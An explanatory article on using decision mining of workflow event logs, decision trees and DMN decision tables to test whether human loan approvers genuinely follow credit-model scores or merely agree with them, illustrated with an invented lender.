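# Decision mining as a test of whether human approvers follow model scores

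## What does it mean for an approver to follow a score?

Decision mining is a family of techniques for learning from a computer system's records which facts about a case go together with the path the case took. It is a branch of process mining, the study of how organisations carry out routine work such as settling claims or granting loans. In many such workflows, software now gives the case a number, such as the likelihood that a borrower will repay, and a person who sees the number approves or refuses. The organisation can afterwards produce a record with an employee's name against the decision, and it may well offer that record as proof that a person decided. But the record would look the same whether the employee had read the whole file or had glanced at the number and clicked. An analyst can use decision mining to find out whether the number alone predicts what the employee did, though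 it is harder to establish whether the number caused the decision.

### The event log and the decision point

The data come from an event log, a table with one row for each recorded workflow step. As van der Aalst explains in *Process Mining*, most process mining tools require at least three columns, which give the case (a single run through the workflow, such as an order, a patient or a loan application), the activity (the kind of step) and the time. Most systems also record who or what performed the step. The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, publishes a standard format called XES for exchanging logs between tools (IEEE, 2023).

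The rows below belong to an invented lender.

| Case | Activity | Time | Person or system | Amount (€) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4071 | Register application | 09:02 | Web form | 12,000 | |
| 4071 | Compute score | 09:03 | Scoring model | | 74 |
| 4072 | Register application | 09:10 | Web form | 8,500 | |
| 4072 | Compute score | 09:11 | Scoring model | | 57 |
| 4073 | Register application | 09:15 | Web form | 20,000 | |
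| 4073 | Compute score | 09:16 | Scoring model | | 41 |
| 4071 | Approve | 11:40 | Approver 7 | | |
| 4073 | Refuse | 11:48 | Approver 12 | | |
| 4072 | Approve | 11:52 | Approver 7 | | |

The amount and the score are event attributes, values that the log records when a step takes place. An analyst can group the rows by case number to see that application 4072 was for €8,500, had a score of 57 and was approved.

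After the scoring step, an application goes one of two ways. A place where cases divide like this is called a decision point, though cases can divide without anyone making a decision. Rozinat and van der Aalst introduce the method in *Decision Mining in Business Processes* with the example of a survey, where either an answer arrives or the time limit runs out. The rule in their illustration is that survey documents sent by letter, or shortly before Christmas, often fail to come back in time. The technique looks for regularities in the paths that cases take, and it handles an approver's judgement and postal delays in the same way.

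The lender's model gives each application a score between 0 and 100, higher for safer borrowers, before any person has decided. The model's recommendation changes from refuse to approve at the cut-off, here 60. The approver is the person recorded in the log as making the decision, and an override is a human decision that differs from the recommendation. Approver 7 agreed with the model's recommendation on application 4071 and overrode it on 4072, while approver 12 refused 4073, as the model recommended. The table has no column for recommendations or overrides, so an analyst has to work them out from the score and the cut-off in force that day. If the lender changes its cut-off and keeps no dated record of the change, the analyst has to guess.

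Real logs can lack the information needed to tell whether an approver followed a score. The International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence (2017) based its annual challenge on a financial institution's log of 1,202,267 events from 31,509 loan applications, all filed in 2016. The attributes include the amount requested, the purpose of the loan and the customer's credit score. However, the field that marks an offer as accepted refers to acceptance by the customer, and the published description lists no recommendation, cut-off or override. The log's 149 "originators" are employees or systems of the company, so an action recorded in the log was not necessarily taken by a person.

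The analyst also needs to check the order of events, because an approver can only follow a score that was on the screen before the decision. Timestamps do not always show this order. Van der Aalst notes that in one public log from a Dutch academic hospital, 85% of events have the same timestamp as the event before them, since many entries include only a date.

### Agreement and following

The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, and it can be found by counting. Following the score is counterfactual, in that an approver follows the score on a case if a different score would have changed the decision, with the case otherwise the same. For example, approver 7 approved application 4071 at a score of 74. If approver 7 would still have approved it with the same applicant and documents but a displayed score of 45, the approval agreed with the score without following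 it.

Let Y(s) be the decision on an application when the approver sees the score s, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For this pair of scores, following the score on application 4071 means that Y(74) = 1 and Y(45) = 0. The log can contain only the first of these values, because the approver saw only the score of 74.

Researchers therefore usually give up on the single case and estimate an average. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, take a more favourable score H and a less favourable score L and define

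score effect = E[Y(H) − Y(L)],

where E stands for the average over cases. (Their own name for the quantity is algorithmic sensitivity.) If approvers would approve 40% of applications with H on the screen and 30% of them with L, the score effect is 10 percentage points. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a selective American university, and admission rates climbed steadily with the score on display. Showing officers the higher of two available scores for an applicant nevertheless raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is too little to tell apart from zero.

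An average of this kind can be zero even when many decisions depended on the score, because some approvers may distrust the model and react against it, cancelling out the effect of colleagues who follow it. The result also depends on which two scores are compared. An approver might ignore a change from 74 to 71 but refuse approval at 45.

An approver can override a recommendation and still follow the score, so an override does not prove independence either. Suppose approver 7 approves long-standing customers who score up to five points below the cutoff. Approver 7 would then override the recommendation and approve application 4072, which scored 57, but would have refused it at 45.

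Ordinary usage and some of the research literature blur these distinctions. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, reports that judges "follow" the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, 70% of the time. That figure is an agreement rate. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the same assessment and, according to Lee and colleagues' summary, found that providing it to judges had little overall impact on their decisions. The two findings are compatible because judges who would have released most low-risk defendants anyway will usually agree with a tool that recommends releasing them.

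Another possible measure is how often people change their minds. *Man and machine* also cites a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases when they saw algorithmic advice. A participant who already agrees with the advice has nothing to change, so a low figure may mean that participants were stubborn, or it may mean that they rarely disagreed with the advice to begin with. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by defining reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that the person's own prior judgement differed from it. Reliance is therefore undefined when the prior judgement and the recommendation agree.

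The choice of measure affects how much influence advice appears to have. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants answered first on their own and then saw predictions from several AI advisers. On one task, when the advisers agreed, the average agreement fraction was 0.94 and the average switch fraction was 0.67. When the advisers were more divided, these fell to 0.67 and 0.21. Measuring influence by agreement would have overstated it in both conditions, and by more when the advisers were more divided.

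If people were not asked for a first judgement before seeing the advice, a comparison group that works without it can be used instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method for some of its data. Suppose 40% of people working without the AI disagree with its recommendation on a case, but only 10% of those who see the recommendation disagree. The advice has reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. An ordinary approval log contains neither first judgements nor a comparison group. These measures also compare decisions made with and without advice, whereas the definition of following compares decisions made under two different scores. An approver could read files less carefully because a score is present, for example, without being influenced by its value.

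Following a score in this sense is not a fault in itself. A careful approver who treats the score as one piece of evidence among several will sometimes decide differently when the score changes, and the definition does not depend on whether the approver or the model is right. Regulators have a narrower worry, which is that an operator may accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes such a process as in effect equivalent to an automated one and borrows the term "quasi-automation" for it. The EDPS also lists as a flawed assumption the idea that no automated decision takes place if a human supervises the system. Courts and regulators have their own tests of human involvement, but all of them must deal with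 the fact that a person can sign off on a decision without exercising judgement.

The examples in the same document show how easily agreement can be mistaken for evidence of following. Police in Durham, England, deployed a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently went along with its recommendation. The EDPS presents this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. But frequent agreement would also be expected if the officers and the tool were responding to the same criminal records. The evidence is stronger in Poland, where employment offices used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, limited training and local managers who discouraged or even prohibited overrides. These conditions are a reason, apart from the agreement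 itself, to think that the algorithm's category settled the outcome.

Time pressure may produce the same result without any such instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Its countermeasures include auditing a sample of agreements, which is sensible because a reviewer who looks only at overrides will never see a rubber-stamped decision.

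### Ten thousand loan applications

Suppose the invented lender receives 10,000 applications and assigns 500 to each of 20 approvers. The cut-off score is 60, and all the numbers are fictitious.

| Model's recommendation | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (score of 60 or more) | 6,900 | 100 | 7,000 |
| Refuse (score below 60) | 200 | 2,800 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,100 | 2,900 | 10,000 |

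The approvers match the recommendation in 6,900 + 2,800 = 9,700 cases, an agreement rate of 97%. The other 300 decisions are overrides, an average of 15 per approver. Approvers reverse 6.7% of the recommendations to refuse, compared with 1.4% of the recommendations to approve.

The direction of an override matters to the applicant. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines loan scenarios in which a model flags its prediction as uncertain and a human makes the final decision. It finds that refusing an applicant the model rated as low risk raises the most concern about discrimination, while approving a loan despite an uncertain negative prediction is the override most likely to help under-represented applicants. The lender's 300 overrides include 100 refusals of the first type and 200 approvals of the second, but the counts don't show whether the approvers had good grounds for either.

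Approvers grant 98.6% of applications above the cut-off and 6.7% of those below it. The score may not account for the whole gap of about 92 percentage points, because applicants with high scores presumably have steadier incomes and fewer debts than applicants with low ones, and an approver can see those things in the file. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that one fact influences both the score and the decision. If the lender had assigned scores at random, the gap would measure the score's effect.

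At least four explanations fit an agreement rate of 97%. The approvers may copy the score. They may judge each application independently and reach the same answer as the model. They may apply a written policy that the score also reflects, such as a ceiling on debt relative to income. Or they may receive only easy cases, because the lender sends the doubtful ones to someone else. Changing the score on the screen would reverse the decision of an approver who copies it, but not of one who judges independently or applies the debt ceiling. With easy cases, the decision might or might not change, since an approver may either copy the score on an obvious application or read the file. A single approver might also do several of these in one day, such as reading files in the morning and copying scores in the last hour before closing.

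## How does decision mining recover the rule at a workflow branch?

To find out which recorded facts go together with approval, an analyst can start from the method Rozinat and van der Aalst set out in 2006. Later researchers have mostly repaired or extended this method. The worked example from 2006 is an insurer that handles liability claims. The insurer registers a claim, then does either a full check or a check of the policy alone. It evaluates the claim, either rejects it or approves and pays it, and closes the file.

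### From the log to a table

The analyst first needs a process model, a diagram of the orders in which the steps can happen. If the insurer has none, a discovery algorithm can infer one from the sequences of steps in the log. In the example, the result is a Petri net, in which arrows connect circles (called places) to boxes (called transitions, here the steps of the process). A token marks how far a claim has got. It can move from a circle to only one of the boxes that follow, so a circle with two or more outgoing arrows is a decision point. Other kinds of diagram work equally well if the analyst can find the branches in them.

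The insurance model has three such circles. One comes after registration, where a claim goes to the full check or the policy-only check. The other two decision points represent a single decision by the insurer on the outcome of the claim. Approval and payment are separate steps that run in parallel, so the net needs one circle for "pay or reject" and another for "approve or reject".

The analyst finds the path each claim took by searching the log for the first step of each branch. If a claim has an "Issue payment" entry, it took the payment branch.

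The analyst can now build the observation table, in which each row lists the values known before one decision and the path taken. Rozinat and van der Aalst include every attribute that the system wrote before the choice. For the choice of check, these are the amount, customer number and policy type, all recorded at the registration step. By the time of payment, the evaluation step has added a status, "approved" or "rejected".

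That status column would mislead anyone studying approvals. The mined rule for the payment branch is that the insurer pays if the status is "approved". The rule fits every claim but does not explain how the claim was judged, because someone had already evaluated it and recorded the result. Many approval systems also write the verdict into a field and route the case in a later step. In such systems, the analyst has to treat the verdict as the outcome and remove it from the explanatory columns.

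### Learning the tree

The remaining task is to predict the last column of the table from the others, which is a classification problem. Rozinat and van der Aalst use a decision tree, a series of questions about a case in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. They chose the C4.5 algorithm, which can handle numbers, categories and missing values. De Leoni and Mannhardt explain in *Decision Discovery in Business Processes* that most researchers in the field have also preferred trees, because people can read the resulting rules and see which attributes matter.

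RWTH Aachen's *Decision Miner*, a guide to the software that implements the method, describes a sample log of six claims. Two had the full check and four had the policy-only check. The table below uses the same totals, but the individual values are invented.

| Claim | Customer | Policy type | Amount | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C11 | normal | 800 | full |
| 2 | C12 | normal | 700 | full |
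| 3 | C13 | normal | 500 | policy-only |
| 4 | C14 | premium | 300 | policy-only |
| 5 | C15 | premium | 900 | policy-only |
| 6 | C16 | premium | 1,000 | policy-only |

A good question separates the full checks from the policy-only checks. The usual measure of how mixed a group is, entropy, depends on the share p of claims in the group that had the full check:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

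Entropy is 0 if all the claims in a group went the same way and 1 if they divided equally. For the whole table, p is 2/6, so H is 0.918. Splitting the claims by policy type gives two groups of three. The premium group has an entropy of 0 because all its claims had the policy-only check. In the normal group, two of the three claims had the full check, so its entropy is again 0.918. The average entropy, weighted by group size, is 0.459. The information gain of the split is the reduction in entropy, 0.918 − 0.459 = 0.459. The best split on the amount gains only 0.252.

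Asking for the customer's number gives an even higher gain, the full 0.918, because each customer has one claim and so every group is pure. But the resulting tree would be useless for a seventh customer. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is large when a question creates many small groups. The result is 0.459 for policy type and 0.355 for the customer's number, so C4.5 splits on policy type. An application number in a lender's log would cause the same problem, so the analyst should delete it.

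The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. The premium group needs no further split. In the normal group, a split between 500 and 700 separates the claims perfectly, provided the analyst allows groups as small as one claim.

Each path from the top of the tree to a prediction is a rule, with an "and" between its conditions. The path to the full check is

policy type = normal AND amount > 500.

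Two paths lead to the policy-only check, and the analyst joins them with an "or": (normal AND amount ≤ 500) OR premium. This simplifies to premium OR amount ≤ 500. Analysts can also write such rules as a decision table in DMN, a standard notation.

The rule does not include a reason. Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest that premium members may have certain guarantees, but that is a guess. The exact threshold is also uncertain, since any figure from 500 to just under 700 would sort these six claims correctly. If a lender's cut-off were 60 and no applicant had scored 58 or 59, a mined threshold of 58 would fit its log as well as the true one.

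### Steps that are invisible, repeated or out of order

The basic method works if each branch begins with a step that has its own name in the log, but real processes often lack this. Some steps exist only in the model, to route cases, and leave no log entry. Rozinat and van der Aalst handle these invisible steps by searching further along the branch for the next steps that do leave entries, any of which then identifies the branch. The search stops where branches rejoin, because a later step could belong to any of them. If it finds no usable step before then, their method drops the branch from the analysis.

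Duplicate labels cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a lender's approval and refusal branches both begin with an entry called "Send letter". The entry does not show which branch the case took, so the analyst again has to look for the next unambiguous step, such as "Pay out loan". However, if a refused application has no further entries, the analyst would have to infer the refusal from the absence of a payout. The 2006 method could not yet express a rule based on a missing entry.

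Loops make it harder to count decisions. If an applicant can resubmit documents and receive a new decision each time, one case should supply several rows to the observation table. If the loop begins only after the decision, the same step may recur for other reasons, and only its first occurrence counts. If the decision is whether to repeat the loop, every occurrence except the first counts as that decision. A button added to the software partly solves this problem by splitting a case with several decisions into several cases. According to RWTH Aachen, the split is necessary because the program always uses the last value of an attribute within the selected scope. An early refusal could otherwise be paired with the score from a later attempt. The analyst can also widen the scope from earlier steps to the whole case, but this would include scores that the system rewrote after the decision.

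People also skip steps or do them in the wrong order. In 2013, de Leoni and van der Aalst proposed a fix for this, which de Leoni and Mannhardt explain with an invented loan process. An employee should verify each request and then choose a simple assessment, an advanced one or none. One customer's request goes straight to the simple assessment without verification. That row therefore has no verification value, which C4.5 can handle if the analyst knows the value is missing. But employees verify a loan again after each renegotiation, so a program could easily use the previous round's result as the current one.

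The analyst repairs the log by aligning it with the model, which means finding the permitted sequence of steps that differs least from the recorded one. If the model requires a step that the log lacks, the alignment inserts the step and marks its values as missing. If the log contains a step that the model does not allow at that point, the analysis ignores the entry. Deleting every case that breaks the model would leave few cases if most have some small irregularity. The alignment also inserts routing steps that are never logged, wherever the model requires them.

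This repair may give an approver's row a score that the approver had not seen. In de Leoni and Mannhardt's other example, an employee completes the simple assessment and only afterwards records a failed verification. They point out that this result came too late to have influenced the choice. Yet the alignment they print ignores the early assessment and inserts a new one after the verification, so the row for the assessment contains the failed result. Moving the verification instead would require the same number of changes and leave a missing value in that row. An analyst should therefore check the original order if an approval entry comes before a score entry.

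In *Decision Mining Revisited* (2016), Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues cite evidence that alignment introduces negligible error when a log already follows the model reasonably well. *Generating Time-Based Label Refinements to Discover More Precise Process Models* (2017) warns, however, that a discovered model that allows too much behaviour may not contain the true decision point, in which case tree learning cannot find the rule.

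Discovery algorithms can also remove rare paths as noise. Mannhardt and others developed a method that keeps a rare path if the recorded data predict when it occurs. De Leoni and Mannhardt describe its use on a Dutch hospital's billing process, where it preserved six infrequent paths. A hospital expert could attribute one to intensive care and to cases where no billing code was available. Another path went straight from a failed code to a bill. It depended on case type and medical specialty, and the expert could not explain it. If a lender sends overrides through a separate step, such as a supervisor's review, an ordinary discovery algorithm might remove the overrides as noise, even though they are the cases of interest.

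### Conditions that compare two columns

A standard tree compares one attribute with a fixed number, as in "amount > 500", but some rules compare two attributes. If the lender in the earlier example raised its approval cut-off from a score of 60 to 65, the rule that held both before and after the change would be "score ≥ cut-off in force that day". A standard tree would have to approximate this rule with a combination of fixed score and date thresholds.

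Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, describe a fairly simple solution. Before learning the tree, the program compares every pair of numerical columns and adds the results to the table as new true-or-false columns. The tree can then use a single split to test whether the score is at least the cut-off. However, this makes the table much larger. Ten numerical columns form 45 pairs, and applying six comparison signs to each pair adds 270 columns, many redundant and most meaningless. With so many columns to choose from, the algorithm is more likely to find one that fits by chance.

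### Overlapping rules

All these methods assume that the recorded facts determine the path, so two identical rows should have the same outcome. Mannhardt and colleagues argue that this is rarely true in practice, because people act on circumstances that the system does not record. When identical rows have different outcomes, a decision tree predicts the majority outcome and counts the rest as errors.

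Decision mining can let rules overlap, so that the same facts may permit more than one path. The program first builds an ordinary decision tree. At each endpoint, it collects the cases the tree predicted wrongly and builds a second tree from those alone. It then adds the new conditions to the existing rules with an "or".

Two measures describe what the analyst gains and loses. Fitness is the share of decisions that comply with the rules:

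fitness = 1 − (decisions that break a rule ÷ all decisions).

Precision compares the behaviour in the log with the behaviour the rules allow. If the rules permit every path in every case, fitness is perfect, because no decision can break them, but precision is low. Precision is perfect when the rules always permit exactly one path, but then every exception lowers fitness. Allowing rules to overlap raises fitness but lowers precision somewhat.

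Mannhardt and colleagues tested the technique on more than 150,000 Italian traffic fines and on 1,056 hospital patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening condition typically caused by an infection. At one point in the hospital process, patients go to normal care, to intensive care or home. The ordinary tree sent everyone with a lactate measurement to normal care and everyone else home. It had no rule for intensive care, although the log contains patients who went there. The overlapping rules also allowed intensive care for patients with a lactate measurement and low blood pressure, a medically plausible rule. Mannhardt and colleagues think the final choice depended on facts the log didn't record.

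The technique did not always produce an informative rule. At another hospital decision point, it produced the rule "always allowed" for all three paths. This may be an accurate description of the data, since the alternative rules tried there were wrong in about a third of cases.

Approval and refusal are a difficult case for this method because there are only two paths. For the lender's 10,000 applications, the rule "approve at 60 or more, refuse below 60" has a fitness of 0.97, the same as the agreement rate, because 300 overrides break it. Below 60, the wrongly predicted cases are the 200 approvals. A second tree built from these cases cannot split them, because they all have the same outcome. The program can only allow approval for the whole range below 60, and it does so if the number of wrong cases exceeds a minimum set by the analyst. If the minimum is 150, the 200 approvals exceed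 this but the 100 refusals at 60 or above do not, so the new rules allow approval at any score and refusal only below 60.

Fitness rises to 0.99, but the analyst has learned little. The rules would be the same whether all 200 approvals had scores between 55 and 59 or were scattered down to 10, unless the first tree had already separated those scores. Mannhardt and colleagues acknowledge this limit for decision points with two paths. An overlap also doesn't show why similar cases took different paths. The approvers may have known something that isn't in the log, or they may have been inconsistent.

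### Accurate rules that are not the real rules

A rule with few errors may still not be the one people used. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma compared three programs: an ordinary decision tree, an older tool called BranchMiner that can compare columns, and their own extended tree, which uses the added true-or-false columns. They trained each program on 90% of the cases and measured its accuracy on the rest. They also counted how many of the rule's actual conditions each program found.

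The cleanest test used 2,000 simulated workpieces from a factory. A workpiece passes if each of three measurements lies within its permitted range, and the log records both the measurements and the ranges. The ordinary tree was 100% accurate but found none of the six true conditions, because it used fixed numbers instead of comparing the measurements with the ranges. BranchMiner was 98.7% accurate and found one of the six. The extended tree was 100% accurate and found all six. The score of zero slightly understates the ordinary tree's result, since its numbers were close to the real limits (9.5 where the limit was 10, for example). But its rule would fail as soon as the factory changed the permitted ranges, and an analyst couldn't have known this from the accuracy figure.

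On a log of travel expenses, the ordinary tree again reached 100% accuracy, with the rule that a trip had gone over budget if the overspent amount exceeded 10.11. This rule reveals little, because the overspent amount already shows whether a trip went over budget. The extended tree's rule was that a trip went over budget if the declared costs exceeded the requested budget. This is surely closer to what "over budget" means, but it was only 83% accurate.

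The third test used the public log of loan applications from 2016, and all three programs did poorly, with accuracies of 70% to 73%. The ordinary tree produced a chain of 16 conditions, several of them about the number of monthly payments. BranchMiner's entire rule was that an offer succeeds if the credit score differs from the monthly cost. Almost any application would satisfy that condition, so the 70% may be little more than the share of offers that succeeded. The extended tree included some conditions that made no sense and one that the authors considered sensible, which was that the amount offered was at least the amount requested.

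The paper suggests that the loan log may be missing the deciding facts, such as an offer from another bank. This is quite likely, because in this log the customer decides whether to accept. A credit score in a rule for that decision would therefore not be evidence that the lender's employees followed the score.

Three data sets are a small basis for general claims, and the true rules for the two real ones had to be guessed. Still, one example is enough to show that high accuracy does not guarantee the right rule, and the paper provides more than one. It recommends treating mined rules as candidates for someone who knows the business to examine. De Leoni and Mannhardt are more confident and consider decision mining mature enough for production use. Both views may be right for different purposes. A rule that predicts the path is good enough to forecast workloads even if its conditions are accidental,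 but the conditions themselves must be right to show what approvers relied on.

### Rules that change, and newer methods

The methods so far analyse a finished log, so they may blend two rules if the practice changed partway through. Online decision mining updates the rules as events arrive. *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) describes a program that first collects a batch of cases, 200 by default, and learns a tree from it. The program then monitors the tree's accuracy, the share of cases that take each path and the average of each attribute. If one of these shifts significantly, it learns a new tree from recent cases.

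The program was tested on simulated loan applications in which the rule changed after 2,500 of 5,000 cases. When the threshold for an extensive check fell from 80,000 to 50,000, the program detected the change 505 cases later. When a third type of check was added, it detected the change after 62 cases but learned the wrong rule, and did not correct it until more than 1,000 cases after the change. At the invented lender, 505 cases would be about 5% of the applications in the log.

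On the real loan log from 2016, the program replaced its rules 19 times, and the exact numbers in them changed each time. One rule in the final set was that a customer accepts an offer if the credit score is above 324. The authors doubt that anything real had changed and attribute the replacements to insufficient data. An organisation that used such a monitor to detect approvers relying more or less on a score would also need to rule out insufficient data. The monitor tracks only averages, so it could also miss a change in which some approvers became stricter and others more lenient by the same amount.

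Part of the instability comes from the trees. Park, Küsters and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Decision Mining for Operational Support*, note that a single new case can produce a completely different tree. They replace the tree with stronger methods such as neural networks, and use SHAP values to estimate each attribute's contribution to a prediction. A SHAP value for the score would describe how the analyst's model uses the score, which may differ from how the approver used it. The stronger methods do not always predict better. At one decision point in a public log of loan offers, a neural network and an ordinary tree both scored 0.7955 out of 1.

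Researchers still use the older techniques as components. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (2026) presents a method for predicting all the remaining steps of a case. The method aligns the log with a model, trains a separate classifier for each decision point and extracts rules from it, much as de Leoni and van der Aalst did. The approach it adapts used only attributes of the whole case, but the new method adds values that change from event to event, including the most recent value and summaries of earlier ones. If a lender recalculates a score while an application is open, the analyst needs these attributes to recover the score that applied at the moment of decision. *Discovery of Decision Synchronization Patterns from Event Logs* (2026) also cites both the original method and the work on overlapping rules.

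### Telling people from software

A mined rule such as "approve if the score is at least 60" could describe an employee's decisions or a line of code. *Discovering Business Rules from Business Process Models* (2017) distinguishes manual decision points, where people often rely on subjective judgement, from programmed ones, where software applies explicit rules. Both kinds look the same in a process model, and a very regular rule does not prove that software made the decision. If the log has a column for the person or system that carried out each step, that column is the obvious evidence.

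In the master's thesis *Human decision point mining in semi-automated workflows*, Houwer (2020) tried to detect human decision points from behaviour. Houwer borrowed the idea from online games, where researchers find automated players by looking for patterns of play that differ from people's. Houwer planned to mine all the decision points in a process, describe typical human behaviour in a second model, and compare the two to see which decisions looked human.

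The data were six months of IT support tickets from a company's workflow system. Removing incomplete tickets left 11,746 tickets and 45,131 events. Houwer obtained plausible models of the order of steps, but the decision-mining software could not produce a tree because the log had too few attributes to learn from. Houwer had found no established list of traits that mark human decisions in office work, so he wrote the behaviour model by hand. The model could not be converted into a format the comparison software accepted, and the thesis reports no results from the comparison.

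The failure is weak evidence about whether the idea could work. The log had only eight fields: the ticket's number, creation time, service, application and status, and the start, end and duration of each status. None identified the person or system that acted. The study of game players that Houwer relied on had about 50 attributes. Houwer recommends a richer data set, and the most useful field to add would be one that identifies the actor.

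Even that field can mislead if software acts through an employee's account, for example by approving every application above the cut-off overnight as approver 7. An analyst can look for approvals made outside working hours or hundreds made within a minute. Rozinat and van der Aalst's software can help by adding waiting times to the observation table. But an employee who clicks through a queue without opening the files can also produce very short times, so speed alone does not show whether a person or a program made the decision.

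## What does a mined decision table show about the role of the score?

A credit manager or an auditor may find a table of rules easier to read than a tree. The usual standard for such tables is Decision Model and Notation (DMN), which the Object Management Group (OMG), a standards consortium, first released in 2015. According to OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026), the current formal version is 1.6, dated September 2026. A beta of version 1.7 came out the same month.

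### The diagram and the table

One of the two parts of a DMN model is the decision requirements diagram, which shows which inputs each decision needs and which decisions depend on others. *Tackling the DM Challenges with cDMN* (Vandevelde, Aerts and Vennekens, 2021) gives the example of a museum that sets ticket prices. The inputs are the visitor's age and the exhibition, and a separate decision uses the age to determine whether the visitor is an adult. At the invented lender, the diagram might have arrows from income and debts to the score, and another from the score to the approval decision.

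The other part is the decision table, which contains the rules for one decision. The lender's simplest table is a score-only model, because it predicts the approver's decision from the score alone.

| Row | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ 60 | approve |
| 2 | < 60 | refuse |

Analysts usually write the conditions in the standard's Friendly Enough Expression Language or its simpler form, S-FEEL. In S-FEEL, a dash accepts any value and [50..59] accepts values from 50 to 59. Each condition applies to one column, so to handle a cut-off that changes over time, the analyst can add a decision that subtracts the cut-off in force from the score. The table can then test whether the result is at least 0.

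Each table also has a hit policy, which determines what happens when a case matches more than one row. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) describes five. Under Unique, the default, no case may match more than one row. Any permits several matches if they all give the same output. First uses the earliest matching row, Priority uses the matching row with the highest rank, and Collect combines the outputs of all matching rows.

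Under every policy except Collect, the table gives a single answer for each set of inputs, which suits a calculation better than a group of people. The lender's table gives "refuse" for all 3,000 applications below 60, although approvers granted 200 of them. The overlapping rules from the previous section, which allow approval at any score and refusal only below 60, would be an error under Unique. Under First, whichever rule came second would never apply to an application below 60. An analyst who wants to describe what approvers did should therefore print, next to each row, how many cases it covers and how many it gets wrong.

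### A third row for guarantors

The two-row table is right in 9,700 of the lender's 10,000 cases. Suppose the log also records whether an applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower doesn't. Guarantors back 180 of the 3,000 applications that scored below 60, and approvers granted 150 of those 180.

| Row | Score | Guarantor | Decision | Cases | Right | Wrong |
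|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ 60 | – | approve | 7,000 | 6,900 | 100 |
| 2 | < 60 | yes | approve | 180 | 150 | 30 |
| 3 | < 60 | no | refuse | 2,820 | 2,770 | 50 |
| Total | | | | 10,000 | 9,820 | 180 |

The extra column raises accuracy only from 97% to 98.2%, but it cuts errors by 40%, from 300 to 180. The new table also accounts for three quarters of the 200 approvals below the cut-off, which the two-row table had treated as unexplained exceptions.

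The extra column also changes the apparent role of the score. Below the cut-off, approvers granted 83% of applications with a guarantor and 1.8% of those without one. If approvers grant the usual 98.6% of applications above the cut-off, with or without a guarantor, the gap in approval rates across the cut-off is 97 percentage points for applicants without a guarantor but only 15 for applicants with one. The two-row table would not show this difference.

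Whether the program finds the third row depends on how heavily the analyst prunes the tree by removing branches that cover few cases or add little accuracy. If each row must cover at least 2% of the log, or 200 cases, the program cannot create the third row, which covers 180. The guarantor exception also disappears if each new split has to improve accuracy by 2 points. Pruning is meant to remove rules that fit by chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation here. If guarantors made no difference, approvers would have granted about 12 of the 180 applications instead of 150. To avoid both keeping chance rules and losing real ones, an analyst can grow a larger tree and check whether its small branches also hold in cases the program did not learn from.

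The order of the rows can mislead too. The lender could use the First policy and write the same rules like this:

| Row | Score | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | yes | approve |
| 2 | ≥ 60 | – | approve |
| 3 | – | – | refuse |

This table gives the same answer as the previous table for every application. But suppose that 6% of applicants above the cut-off have a guarantor, the same share as below it. The guarantor row then covers another 420 applications, for a total of 600 instead of 180. Someone who counted cases by row would conclude that guarantors mattered much more and the score rather less, though nothing about the approvers had changed. The software company Red Hat repeats the standard's description of hit policies in a development task. According to that description, First tables are common but not considered good practice, because their meaning depends on the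 order of the rows and readers cannot easily see the decision logic as a whole.

### Checking for gaps and overlaps

Tables can themselves contain errors. If the first row of the lender's two-row table were "> 60", an application with a score of exactly 60 would match no row. If the first row stayed the same and the second were "≤ 60", the application would match both rows and be both approved and refused.

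Calvanese and colleagues find such errors by treating each input column as a dimension and each row as a box that covers the cases it applies to. Rules overlap where their boxes share space, and a rule is missing wherever no box covers the space. The program moves a line along the first dimension, keeps a list of the boxes that the line crosses, and then compares those boxes along the next dimension. It reports the exact region that a missing rule should cover, so the analyst knows which row to add.

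The researchers tested the program on tables mined from 235,629 loans issued through LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending marketplace. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade, from A to G, and turned every path through a tree into a row. The nine tables had between about 500 and 1,500 rows. Because a tree sends each case down exactly one path, none of the tables had gaps or overlaps, so the researchers added some by widening or narrowing a condition in 10% of the rows. The slowest check took about 31 seconds. On the largest table with three columns, the program reported 812 sets of overlapping rows. A method that imitated the output of Signavio, a commercial editor, reported 23,115 because it also listed smaller combinations within each set and sometimes repeated the same overlap.

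A table taken directly from a decision tree will therefore pass these checks however badly it describes the approvers. The lender's two-row table passes, although it leaves out the guarantors. The checks are more useful for tables in which someone has rounded a threshold or merged two rows by hand, and for official rules that people wrote without a tree.

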